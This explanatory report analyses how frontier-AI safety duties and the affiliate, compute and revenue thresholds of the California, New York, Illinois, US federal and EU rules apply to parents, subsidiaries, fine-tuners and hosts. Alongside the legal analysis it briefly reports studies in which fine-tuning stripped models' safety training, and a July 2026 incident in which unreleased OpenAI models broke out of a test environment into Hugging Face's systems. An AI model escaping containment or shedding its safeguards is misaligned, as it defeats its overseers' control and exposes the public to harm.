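# Assigning safety obligations across subsidiaries, fine-tuners and model hosts in the AI supply chain

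## What is the AI supply chain, and which safety duties have to be assigned in it?

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that make AI models and bring them to users. Chip makers, cloud companies and data suppliers provide the inputs, other companies train or adapt the models, and businesses offer the products people use. One firm can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models, sells access to them and runs ChatGPT. But the work is often split between firms, so lawmakers who want models tested, guarded and monitored have to decide which firm owes each duty.

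A safety obligation is a legal duty to do something that lowers risk. Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and it may fall on a company that had no safety obligation.

A case from March 2026 illustrates how several companies can contribute to one AI product. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2, which it had built by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi through a platform run by a third company, Fireworks AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) adds that the commercial licence also ran through Fireworks. Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Cursor confirmed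 the model's origin only after users had found traces of Kimi. Until then, customers could not tell from the announcement that another company had trained the base model, or whether anyone had tested it.

### Weights and access

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy of them can run or change the model. The usual way to change it is fine-tuning, which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines as further training after the main training run, typically on a much smaller dataset.

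Developers choose how much access to give to their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out a scale that runs from models nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone can download together with their code and training data. The two most important levels here are API access and open release. Under API (application programming interface) access, a customer's software sends requests to a model that stays on someone else's servers. Under open release, the developer publishes the weights. Under a private licence, which falls between the two, the developer gives a named company a copy of the weights, subject to terms. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer supplies the model and computing power, and the customer supplies data and expertise.

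A developer that runs its own model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a customer, update safeguards and discontinue the model (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the developer can check who its customers are before serving them. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer has none of these controls over that copy and can't make anyone install a corrected version. Websites that store models can take a file down, which stops casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report* says that determined users will find another copy.

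The developer can still rely on licence terms, but they are weaker than they look. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited. A private licence to one known company should be easier to enforce than the terms of a public release, since the developer knows whom to sue, but a lawsuit does not itself delete the company's copy of the model.

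### Four companies

The rest of the discussion uses one invented chain.

Parent company P has annual revenue of $2 billion and owns all of L, a laboratory with annual revenue of $40 million. L trains a model using 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations, the standard measure of training compute). This is above the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model under California and New York law. L licenses the model's weights to T, a fine-tuner in which neither P nor L has a stake. T trains the model further using 10^23 FLOP, about 1/1,500 of what L used. A host, H, runs T's version on its servers and sells access to businesses, which build products on it.

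L is the developer, and T is both a licensee and a fine-tuner. If P owned a second subsidiary, that company would be L's sister. Sister companies can matter a lot because a group may put its data centres in one company, its patents and copyrights in another and its researchers in a third.

| Company | Retrain | Inspect | Monitor use | Withdraw access | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, parent | By instructing L | Through L | Through L | Through L | By instructing L |
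| L, developer | Its own copy | Weights, training data, test results | On its own service, not on H's | Can end T's licence; T's copy still exists | Can send T new weights; T decides whether to use them |
| T, fine-tuner | Yes | Weights and its own data; L's records only if L shares them | Only what H passes on | Can tell H to stop, if their contract allows | Yes |
| H, host | Technically yes; its contract may forbid it | The weights it stores, but little of their history | Yes | Yes, customer by customer | Can swap the copy it runs or add filters |
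| Business using H's service | No | Outputs only | Its own users | Its own product | Its own filters and instructions |

No party in the table can carry out every safety duty, because both knowledge and control are divided among them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while customers know the use but may never hear about the failures. Companies in the middle adapt the model for the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the developer. The paper draws on earlier legal work which holds that accountability makes sense only where one party has both the knowledge and the control, but no party in the chain from P to H has both.

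One option is to assign safety duties by ability. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that each company take on the risk work for which it has the information, the capability, or the chance to develop that capability. This sensible approach guards against a problem that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes in other software markets, where providers pushed risk management onto customers who had no practical control. But the profile applies the same formula to developers and to the companies downstream of them, so L and T could each conclude that the other was better placed to do the work.

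It also matters which part a company has changed. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found that most of them drew the boundary between a model and a system poorly. It proposes that a model consists of its architecture and trained weights, and that a system is the model plus other parts, including an interface. By that definition, T has altered the model, but H would alter only the system by putting a filter in front of the model. A Chinese court drew a similar line when it convicted the makers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to what they had built around the model rather than to the model itself.

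### The duties

Six duties come up again and again in laws and proposals.

The most obvious duty is testing before release. The EU AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to do this and to ensure cybersecurity. L can test the model it trained, but its results do not carry over to T's version. Williams and colleagues review one study that found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and another that showed that a customer could covertly fine-tune GPT-4 through an API until it acted on harmful instructions. Somebody therefore has to test the model again after T has fine-tuned it. T is the natural candidate, though it may not know what L found or which dangers L was worried about.

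A safety framework is a published document in which a company states what dangers it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written one. In a corporate group, the difficulty is deciding which company should adopt the framework. If P's board decides when L's models are released, a framework that binds only L's managers does not bind the people who make that decision.

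The duty to secure the weights has to apply to every company that holds them, in the example L, T and H, because a thief needs to get into only one. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. It also found that some developers had promised to defend against criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, while others had made no public promise.

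H can most easily monitor for misuse, because requests pass through its servers. L learns about them only if H or T reports back. If T published its version for download, no one could monitor all its use centrally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers in that position can neither detect patterns of abuse nor trace a particular misuse to its source.

Incident reporting means telling a regulator when something goes seriously wrong. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have committed to tracking and reporting serious incidents. In a supply chain, the company that sees an incident is often not the one that can explain it. Incidents can also happen before a model is released. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for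 others. A reporting duty that began at release would not have covered that incident.

The last duty is withdrawal, which means no longer offering a model that turns out to be dangerous. H can do this within minutes for its own customers. L can stop licensing the model, and can demand that T stop too if the licence gives it that right. Withdrawal has almost no effect after an open release, which is a strong reason to put more weight on testing before release.

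### Separate companies and limited liability

The law treats P and L as separate, although the example so far has treated them almost as one organisation. Each company is a legal person that owns property, signs contracts, and sues and is sued in its own name. L is responsible for its own debts, and P, as a shareholder, can ordinarily lose only what it put into L. This rule is called limited liability.

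Suppose the model contributes to $300 million of damage, courts hold L responsible, and L's assets and insurance come to $50 million. The victims collect $50 million, and P loses the value of its shares in L. The other $250 million goes unpaid unless P gave a guarantee, did something wrong itself, or faces a court willing to disregard the legal separation between P and L.

The rule is defensible because it lets people invest in a business without risking everything they own, and lets a large company try something risky without endangering the rest of its operations. Safety obligations raise a different problem, because a duty to test or to secure weights requires money and staff before any harm occurs. If the duty falls on L alone, a company with $40 million of revenue has to meet it, while the company that sets L's budget has no obligation.

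### Bright-line tests and control tests

Lawmakers who want to reach P need a rule for when two companies count as connected. There are two basic designs.

A bright-line test depends on a fixed number or fact. For example, a rule might treat any company that holds more than 50% of L's shares as responsible along with L. Anyone can quickly check whether the rule applies, and P knows before it acts whether it will be responsible. But P also knows it could avoid the rule and keep control of L by selling 51% of the shares to friendly investors who agree to vote as P tells them.

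A control test depends on who can in fact direct the company, whatever share they own. The regulator would look at who appoints L's directors, who approves its budget and who can veto a release. P's sale to its friends would not change the result. But the regulator has to obtain and interpret the shareholder agreement, and honest companies may be unsure for years whether the rule covers them. Borderline cases are harder still. If L could not survive a month without one cloud company's servers, that company has great power over L. The regulator would have to decide whether that power amounts to control or the company is only an important supplier, a question that does not arise under a 50% rule.

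The same choice arises for T. California and New York use a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models, and EU guidelines use a share of training compute to decide when a fine-tuner takes on a provider's duties. T has done almost nothing by any compute measure, but a small number of operations can greatly change a model's risk. Williams and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and other work in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. Cursor is at the opposite extreme from T, since it attributed only about a quarter of Composer 2's compute to the base model. A compute measure would rank the two correctly by effort, but not necessarily by danger.

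Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that nobody can cleanly separate a fine-tuned model into L's part and T's part. Under any test, a court would therefore have to reconstruct what T changed and whether that change led to the harm.

### A map of the real chain

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on which organisations are connected to each other. Cen and colleagues began with 36 companies and institutes that provide large models and ran Google searches on each, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, for links such as partnerships, investments and acquisitions. They then used a language model to extract pairs of linked organisations, and the type of link, from the pages. The resulting dataset draws on more than 13,000 documents and covers about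 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after excluding names that appeared fewer than three times.

Most links between companies in the AI supply chain are partnerships, supply relationships or investments. The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of these links.

Companies linked by supply are often also linked by ownership. The AI developer xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Grok, xAI's model, powers features on X. SpaceX, a rocket company, therefore owns both the developer and one of the main places where people encounter its model, much as P owns L. Tesla, which had invested $2 billion in xAI, received permission to convert that investment into a small stake in SpaceX.

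An ownership threshold and a control test could treat partial stakes differently. Meta paid $14.3 billion in a deal that gave it 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for Meta and Google. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, holds about 11% of the French developer Mistral AI and has an advisory seat on its strategic committee. Under a rule set at more than 50%, neither Meta nor ASML would count as an owner. Under a control test, the answer would depend on voting and veto rights that press reports seldom describe. None of this is evidence that Meta chose 49% to stay below the threshold.

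Other links involve no ownership. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft is the host between OpenAI and ByteDance, as H is between T and its customers.

The map has gaps because it relies on public, mostly English-language pages. It is densest around the 36 starting companies, and about 80% of the links, counted month by month, appear in only one document. When the team checked 50 links by hand, 45 were right in every field, four could not be verified and one had the wrong status. This suggests that the recorded links are mostly accurate, but the check reveals little about links the map omits, such as a confidential licence like the one between L and T.

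The map has a more specific drawback for questions about corporate groups. Cen and colleagues note that there is no settled definition of a single organisation, and their main analysis merges DeepMind and Alphabet into Google. That is reasonable for measuring Google's influence, but it removes the distinction between parent and subsidiary, so P and L would appear as a single dot on the map. The published data keep the original names, so anyone studying subsidiaries would have to start there.

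## Which company in a corporate group owes the developer's duties?

In California and New York, the company that trained the model owes the developer's duties. The rest of its corporate group matters mainly because regulators count the whole group's revenue when deciding whether the developer is large. In the example, P's revenue of $2 billion a year makes L a large developer, but L itself must write the safety framework and report incidents.

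California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a final version, closer to California's law, in March 2026. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

### The definitions

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the copy of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, share most of their definitions word for word.

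The 10^26-operation threshold that makes a general-purpose model a frontier model covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material change by the developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train such a model, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same person controls both, directly or through companies in between.

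The definitions do not explain what control means, so 50% ownership is not a set threshold for it. Compute and revenue have fixed thresholds, but a regulator has to apply a control test to decide which companies' revenue to add together.

New York's law defines "person" with a list that includes companies, joint ventures and syndicates, and ends with any "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's definitions do not include the word.

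Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

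New York's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face these fines. Whether the attorney general can fine L therefore depends on who controls it.

### When P owns all of L

L's training run passed the compute threshold, so L is a frontier developer. Its own revenue of $40 million would not make it a large frontier developer, but P is its affiliate, and their combined revenue is well above the revenue threshold.

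P might also be a frontier developer in its own right. The definition covers a person who "initiated the training" and who used, or intends to use, the computing power. P may meet the first condition if its board ordered the training run and paid for it. If P also rented the data centre in its own name, a regulator would have a decent argument that P meets both conditions. The argument is much weaker if L ran everything itself under a budget that P approved once a year.

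If P is only an affiliate but its board decides on releases, L's framework has to describe a review process that L does not run. If P ordered a release that broke the framework, L would be the violator. The maximum fine for a first violation equals 2.5% of L's annual revenue but 0.05% of P's, so it would do little to deter P, even though P bears the cost as L's owner.

### When P cuts its stake to 49%

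The effect of the sale depends on who controls L afterward. Suppose P sells 51% of L to a single buyer with annual revenue of $100 million, and the buyer takes control. L and the buyer have combined annual revenue of $140 million, so L is no longer a large frontier developer and can drop the framework, even though its model is as dangerous as before.

If P instead sells the 51% in equal parts to six friendly funds that let P keep choosing L's directors, P still controls L. L therefore still counts as large, provided the attorney general can prove P's control from the shareholders' private agreements.

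Both laws count revenue from the previous calendar year, but the definitions also give no date for deciding who is an affiliate. If P sold control of L in March 2027, New York could argue that P was L's affiliate when P earned its 2026 revenue, and L would answer that P is no longer its affiliate.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the act's earlier version defined a large developer by compute, and the March amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. The earlier test would have been harder to escape by selling shares, because L's compute is the same whoever owns L.

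### When one company trains the model and its sister sells it

A group can also separate training from sales. Suppose L hands its finished model to a sister company that offers it to the public. The sister company has trained nothing, so it is not a frontier developer. L owes a transparency report when it deploys the model, and both laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party.

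Neither set of definitions specifies whether a sister company is a third party. If it is, L deployed the model when it handed the model over, and had to publish its report by then. If it is not, L could claim that it has deployed nothing, while the sister company that released the model owes no report. A regulator would presumably reply that L made the model available to the public through its sister. That seems the better reading, since otherwise any group could avoid the report by setting up a sales company.

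### When two sisters share the training

Suppose P owns two laboratories, A and B, and each uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train the same model. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used the threshold amount of computing power, and neither A nor B has. Both laws add affiliates' revenue together, but they have no such rule for compute, so on a literal reading no company in the group is a frontier developer.

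The split works only if both companies do some of the training. If A only owns the data centre where B runs the training, B has used all the computing power and is the developer. In the same way, a company that rents servers from a cloud provider is the one using them.

New York's phrase about persons acting in concert probably covers the real split. A and B have the same owner and a common plan to build one model, and it is hard to see what "acting in concert" would mean if it excluded them. Together they would count as a single "person" that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The Act does not specify which of them must publish the framework or how they would divide a fine, but a regulator could pursue both.

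New York might even argue that P belongs to the group because P planned the split. That would put the developer's duties on the parent, which the affiliate definition does not do. A court could well hesitate to accept this argument, because most parents direct their subsidiaries to some extent. If direction alone made them one person, the legislature would have had little need for a separate rule for adding affiliates' revenue.

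California's attorney general would have a harder case without the phrase. The most promising argument is that P initiated the training and used the computing power through A and B, but a court that treats the three as legally separate companies might reject it.

Even New York's wording does not address a group that trains many smaller models. Training ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each would take 9 × 10^26 operations in total, but none would be a frontier model. The reliance on compute also matters for outside fine-tuners such as T, whose own training run is tiny.

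### Investors and New York's ownership filing

The law firm Steptoe has written that affiliates under SB 53 may include major investors, but it gives no reasoning. The test is control, so the size of an investment cannot settle the question. ASML's small stake in Mistral and its advisory seat there would probably not be enough on their own. An investor with a 49% stake might qualify if it could appoint most of the directors or if the other shareholders were too scattered to outvote it.

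Counting an investor as an affiliate adds its revenue to the developer's, but does not give the investor any safety duties. It can also add the revenue of companies unrelated to AI. If a fund controls both L and a supermarket chain, the two are under common control, and the supermarket's sales count towards L's $500 million.

New York, unlike California, requires large frontier developers to disclose their owners. They must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer, even if the shares are registered in another name, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. For publicly traded companies, the threshold is 50%.

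The developer has to renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially. If L transferred its model to a sister company, it would have to file again. Licensing the weights to T would not count as a transfer of ownership, even though T would then hold a full copy.

After P's sale to the six funds, the list would show the office each fund's 8.5% of L next to P's 49%, so the office could ask what they had agreed. If P sold its whole stake, its name would still appear on the list for five years.

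This arrangement has two weaknesses. L is private, but if P is publicly traded, both the 5% rule and the 50% rule seem to apply. L would no doubt prefer the 50% rule, because then it would not have to name any of its shareholders after the sale. More seriously, only large frontier developers have to file. If L decides that P no longer controls it and that its revenue is now below $500 million, it files nothing, and the office never receives the list it would need to check L's conclusion. The office can make rules, and might be able to ask smaller frontier developers for the same information.

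A missing or false filing can cost $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs. The daily amount adds up to $365,000 a year, which P could easily pay to keep its arrangements private.

### The European rule

Under the EU AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If L trains a model and P sells it as a P product, P is the provider. In California and New York, L would be the developer whatever name was on the product.

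The European approach works better for A and B. Whichever company markets the model under its name is the provider, even if its sister company did half the training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its total training compute passes 10^25 operations, however many companies contributed. For models made by a consortium, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines normally treat the coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself may be the provider in some cases.

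The drawback is that a group can influence which company is the provider by choosing whose name to use. P could market the model through a small company with no engineers, which would then owe duties it could not carry out without help from L. EU competition law can treat a parent and its subsidiary as a single economic unit, but the definition of a provider contains no such rule.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

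In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that lawmakers should decide which companies to regulate based on characteristics of the company, such as its spending on AI research, and stop relying on the compute used for a particular model.

They argue partly that training compute is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding, but it almost certainly used too little compute to count under SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Models can also improve after training when they have more computing power to work through a question. Training compute is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to count that work.

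Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that do not come from any one model. A thief might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models might be dangerous in combination if one is a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and the other is weaker but has that knowledge. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

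Their sample rule covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It has no provision for affiliates. If A and B each spent $900 million, P's group would have spent $1.8 billion, but neither laboratory would be covered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this objection and reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with such schemes, including common-control tests in banking and the power to disregard a company's separate identity. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that a bad-faith split would be obvious.

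Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that regulators would notice, but proving the case might take years in court, while the group went on training models. It would be much simpler for the rule to add up affiliates' spending, as the state laws do with revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably not object, since elsewhere in the paper they discuss regulating related entities that act together.

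Counting affiliates' spending would also address one way to evade spending rules. P could let L use its data centre for free, which would make L's spending look small. If the law counted P's spending too, the total would include the cost of the data centre.

A harder problem is that smaller companies may come to have dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this perhaps the more concerning objection and admit they have no very good answer to it. They argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. That is a reasonable defence of regulating large companies, but it does not address a company like T, which could remove a model's safeguards for a tiny fraction of $1 billion.

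California and New York combine regulation of models with regulation of companies. A company comes under their laws because of a model's compute, but a large developer's framework must also cover its internal governance, its security and its own use of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step.

### Illinois and the federal bills

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that on 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require an annual independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

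The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, uses the same affiliate and revenue tests as New York and the same phrase about acting in concert. Its audit could be useful in a corporate group because the auditor must assess whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out its safety duties. An auditor at L should therefore discover whether P's board can overrule those staff.

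The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold for models but measures a developer's size mainly by spending. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A higher tier, with more duties, applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

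L earns $120 million in three years, so it would pass the revenue test without P. If L had also spent $1 billion of its own money on AI, it would still count as large after P sold all its shares in it. The bill is therefore harder to escape through a sale than the state laws are.

However, its definition of an affiliate covers a company that controls another "through an intermediary" but doesn't mention direct control. On a literal reading, P would not be L's affiliate, because P owns L directly, but would become one if it put a holding company between them. This looks like a drafting mistake, and adding the words "directly or indirectly" from the state laws would correct it.

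| | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed text) | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Same | Same | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in 36 months |
| What the law adds up across affiliates | Revenue | Revenue | Revenue | Revenue and AI spending |
| Persons acting in concert | Not in the definitions | Count as one person | Count as one person | Not in the definitions |
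| Ownership filing | None | Every two years | Every year | Every year |

The bill would stop states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill targets. Members introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

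### xAI and X

SpaceX, for example, owns both xAI and the social network X. Under these definitions, if xAI trained a version of Grok with more than 10^26 operations, it is the frontier developer, and the revenues of SpaceX and X count towards its size. X does not become a developer by offering Grok to its users, even though it may be the first to see how they use it.

The result depends on xAI remaining a separate company. If SpaceX dissolved xAI and ran the laboratory as a division, SpaceX would train the models itself and owe the duties directly. Laws on online platforms can apply to X on a different basis, because it operates the service on which people use Grok.

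## When does a company that fine-tunes a model become responsible for it?

In the European Union, a fine-tuner takes on a provider's duties if it significantly changes a general-purpose model. The European Commission's rough test is whether the fine-tuner used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which few companies come close to doing. T used about 1/1,500 of L's compute, so by this test it has none of a provider's duties for its version, even if its training weakened the model's safeguards.

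The AI Act does not specify when a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, mention that companies can fine-tune models into new ones, but they don't set a test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, provide one. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

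### The one-third rule

The rule applies only to a company that is separate from the original provider and does not act on its behalf. If L trained its own model further, or hired T to do so, L would remain the provider and the result would count as the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, confirms that the original provider's later training never creates a new model.

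When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it can be hard to tell which of them modified it. The Commission wants to decide such cases individually, and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. T is the modifier because it holds its own copy of L's weights and trained it for its own purposes. A sister company of L would be a harder case, because P could describe the sister's work either as the sister's own project or as work for L.

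Under the EU AI Act, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for instance to public health or security. If the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, the European Commission takes this as an indication that the model has changed significantly.

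For L's model, the threshold is a third of 1.5 × 10^26, or 5 × 10^25 operations. T used 10^23 operations, 1/500 of the threshold.

If L hasn't told T how much compute L used and T can't estimate the figure, T uses a fallback. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25 operations (the level at which the Act presumes such risk), or about 3.3 × 10^24. T's training run is about 1/33 of that. For any other general-purpose model, the fallback is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

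In L's case, the fallback threshold is one-fifteenth of the true one, which has an odd effect. A fine-tuner that used 10^25 operations on L's model would be a provider if it didn't know L's figure, but not if it did. L could therefore relieve a large customer of a provider's duties by disclosing that figure.

Cursor is one of the few companies that would probably exceed the EU's compute threshold for becoming a provider. If Moonshot's base model accounts for about a quarter of Composer 2's compute, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's, which is about nine times the threshold.

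Since the one-third figure is only an indication, a much smaller modification could in principle make T a provider if it greatly increased the model's systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* weakens this reading by describing the one-third figure as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider, without mentioning that other changes might count. If the Commission pursued T for weakening L's safeguards with 10^23 operations, T would cite the FAQ in its defence.

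### Counting the compute

For a model with systemic risk, a company must count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If it generated 100 private training examples and kept only 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training. The European Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error.

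For many large language models, training compute is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. If L's model had 400 billion parameters, T's 10^23 operations would be enough to train it on about 42 billion tokens. That is a large project for most companies, but it is still far below the threshold.

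When two companies split the training, a model can pass the systemic-risk level without either company taking on the obligations that apply there. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk level of 10^25. The first company never trained a model above that level, and the second used only 22% of the original compute, too little to make it a provider under the one-third test.

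According to Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the Commission's draft guidelines also made a modifier a provider if its work took the combined training compute past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. Hacker and Holweg thought this rightly stopped companies from escaping the rules by dividing up development, but the final guidelines have no such rule. The Commission could still argue that passing 10^25 is itself a significant change in systemic risk, which seems fair, but the modifier would again cite the one-third figure.

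The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market change. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises a newer FAQ, in which a modifier's responsibility may depend on both the level of modification and who has operational control of the result, but it reports no new figure. The 10^25 level may change sooner. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so by April 2026. Raising the level to 10^26 would also raise the systemic-risk fallback tenfold, because the fallback is set at a third of the current level.

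### What a fine-tuner owes above the line

If T had used 6 × 10^25 operations, it would be the provider of its own version, and L would remain the provider of the original. T would have to document only its changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data would cover only the data it had added. If T had no base in the EU, it would need to appoint a representative there.

The heavier duties apply because L's model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that T's version does too, so T would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

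It is less clear whether these duties are also limited to the modification. Both Orrick and the Commission's FAQ describe a modifier's duties that way, but the guidelines apply the limit explicitly only to documentation, copyright and the data summary. T couldn't sensibly test its modification alone, because the model's behaviour comes from both L's and T's training. On the most workable reading, T would test the whole modified model but document only what it had changed.

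### Changes to high-risk systems

Article 25 of the AI Act uses different triggers, none based on compute, for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for recruitment, credit scoring, education and medical care. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one that is already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The previous provider is then no longer responsible as provider of that system. It must still give the new provider information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

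The naming trigger is the easiest to apply. Hacker and Holweg argue that it should cover general-purpose models too, so that a business offering its staff "PromptCompany-GPT" would become a provider of the underlying model. They add that an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would not have this effect. Their version of the rule is therefore easy to avoid, and at least one company has not followed it. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT firm that sold chatbots built on GPT-4 under its own brand. The firm concluded that it was not a model provider because it had changed only the prompts and the documents the model could access.

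A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The conformity assessment is the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a tool that analyses video recordings. CERRE thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification. It is less sure about a retailer that only retrains the system on the past year's applications, or lowers the cut-off score through a menu the vendor supplied.

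A vendor that plans for many kinds of change in its original assessment therefore makes its customers less likely to become providers later. But a planned change to one system can still cause problems in another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' surgical risk and a second to watch for complications after the operation, with alarm thresholds that depend on the first system's score. If an update improves the first system and stays within its vendor's plan, the second system may still give worse warnings, even though nobody has changed it.

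A company can change a system's purpose without any technical work. Suppose one of H's customers uses T's model to filter job applicants. That customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it trained nothing. T retrained the model on billions of tokens but has none of a provider's duties.

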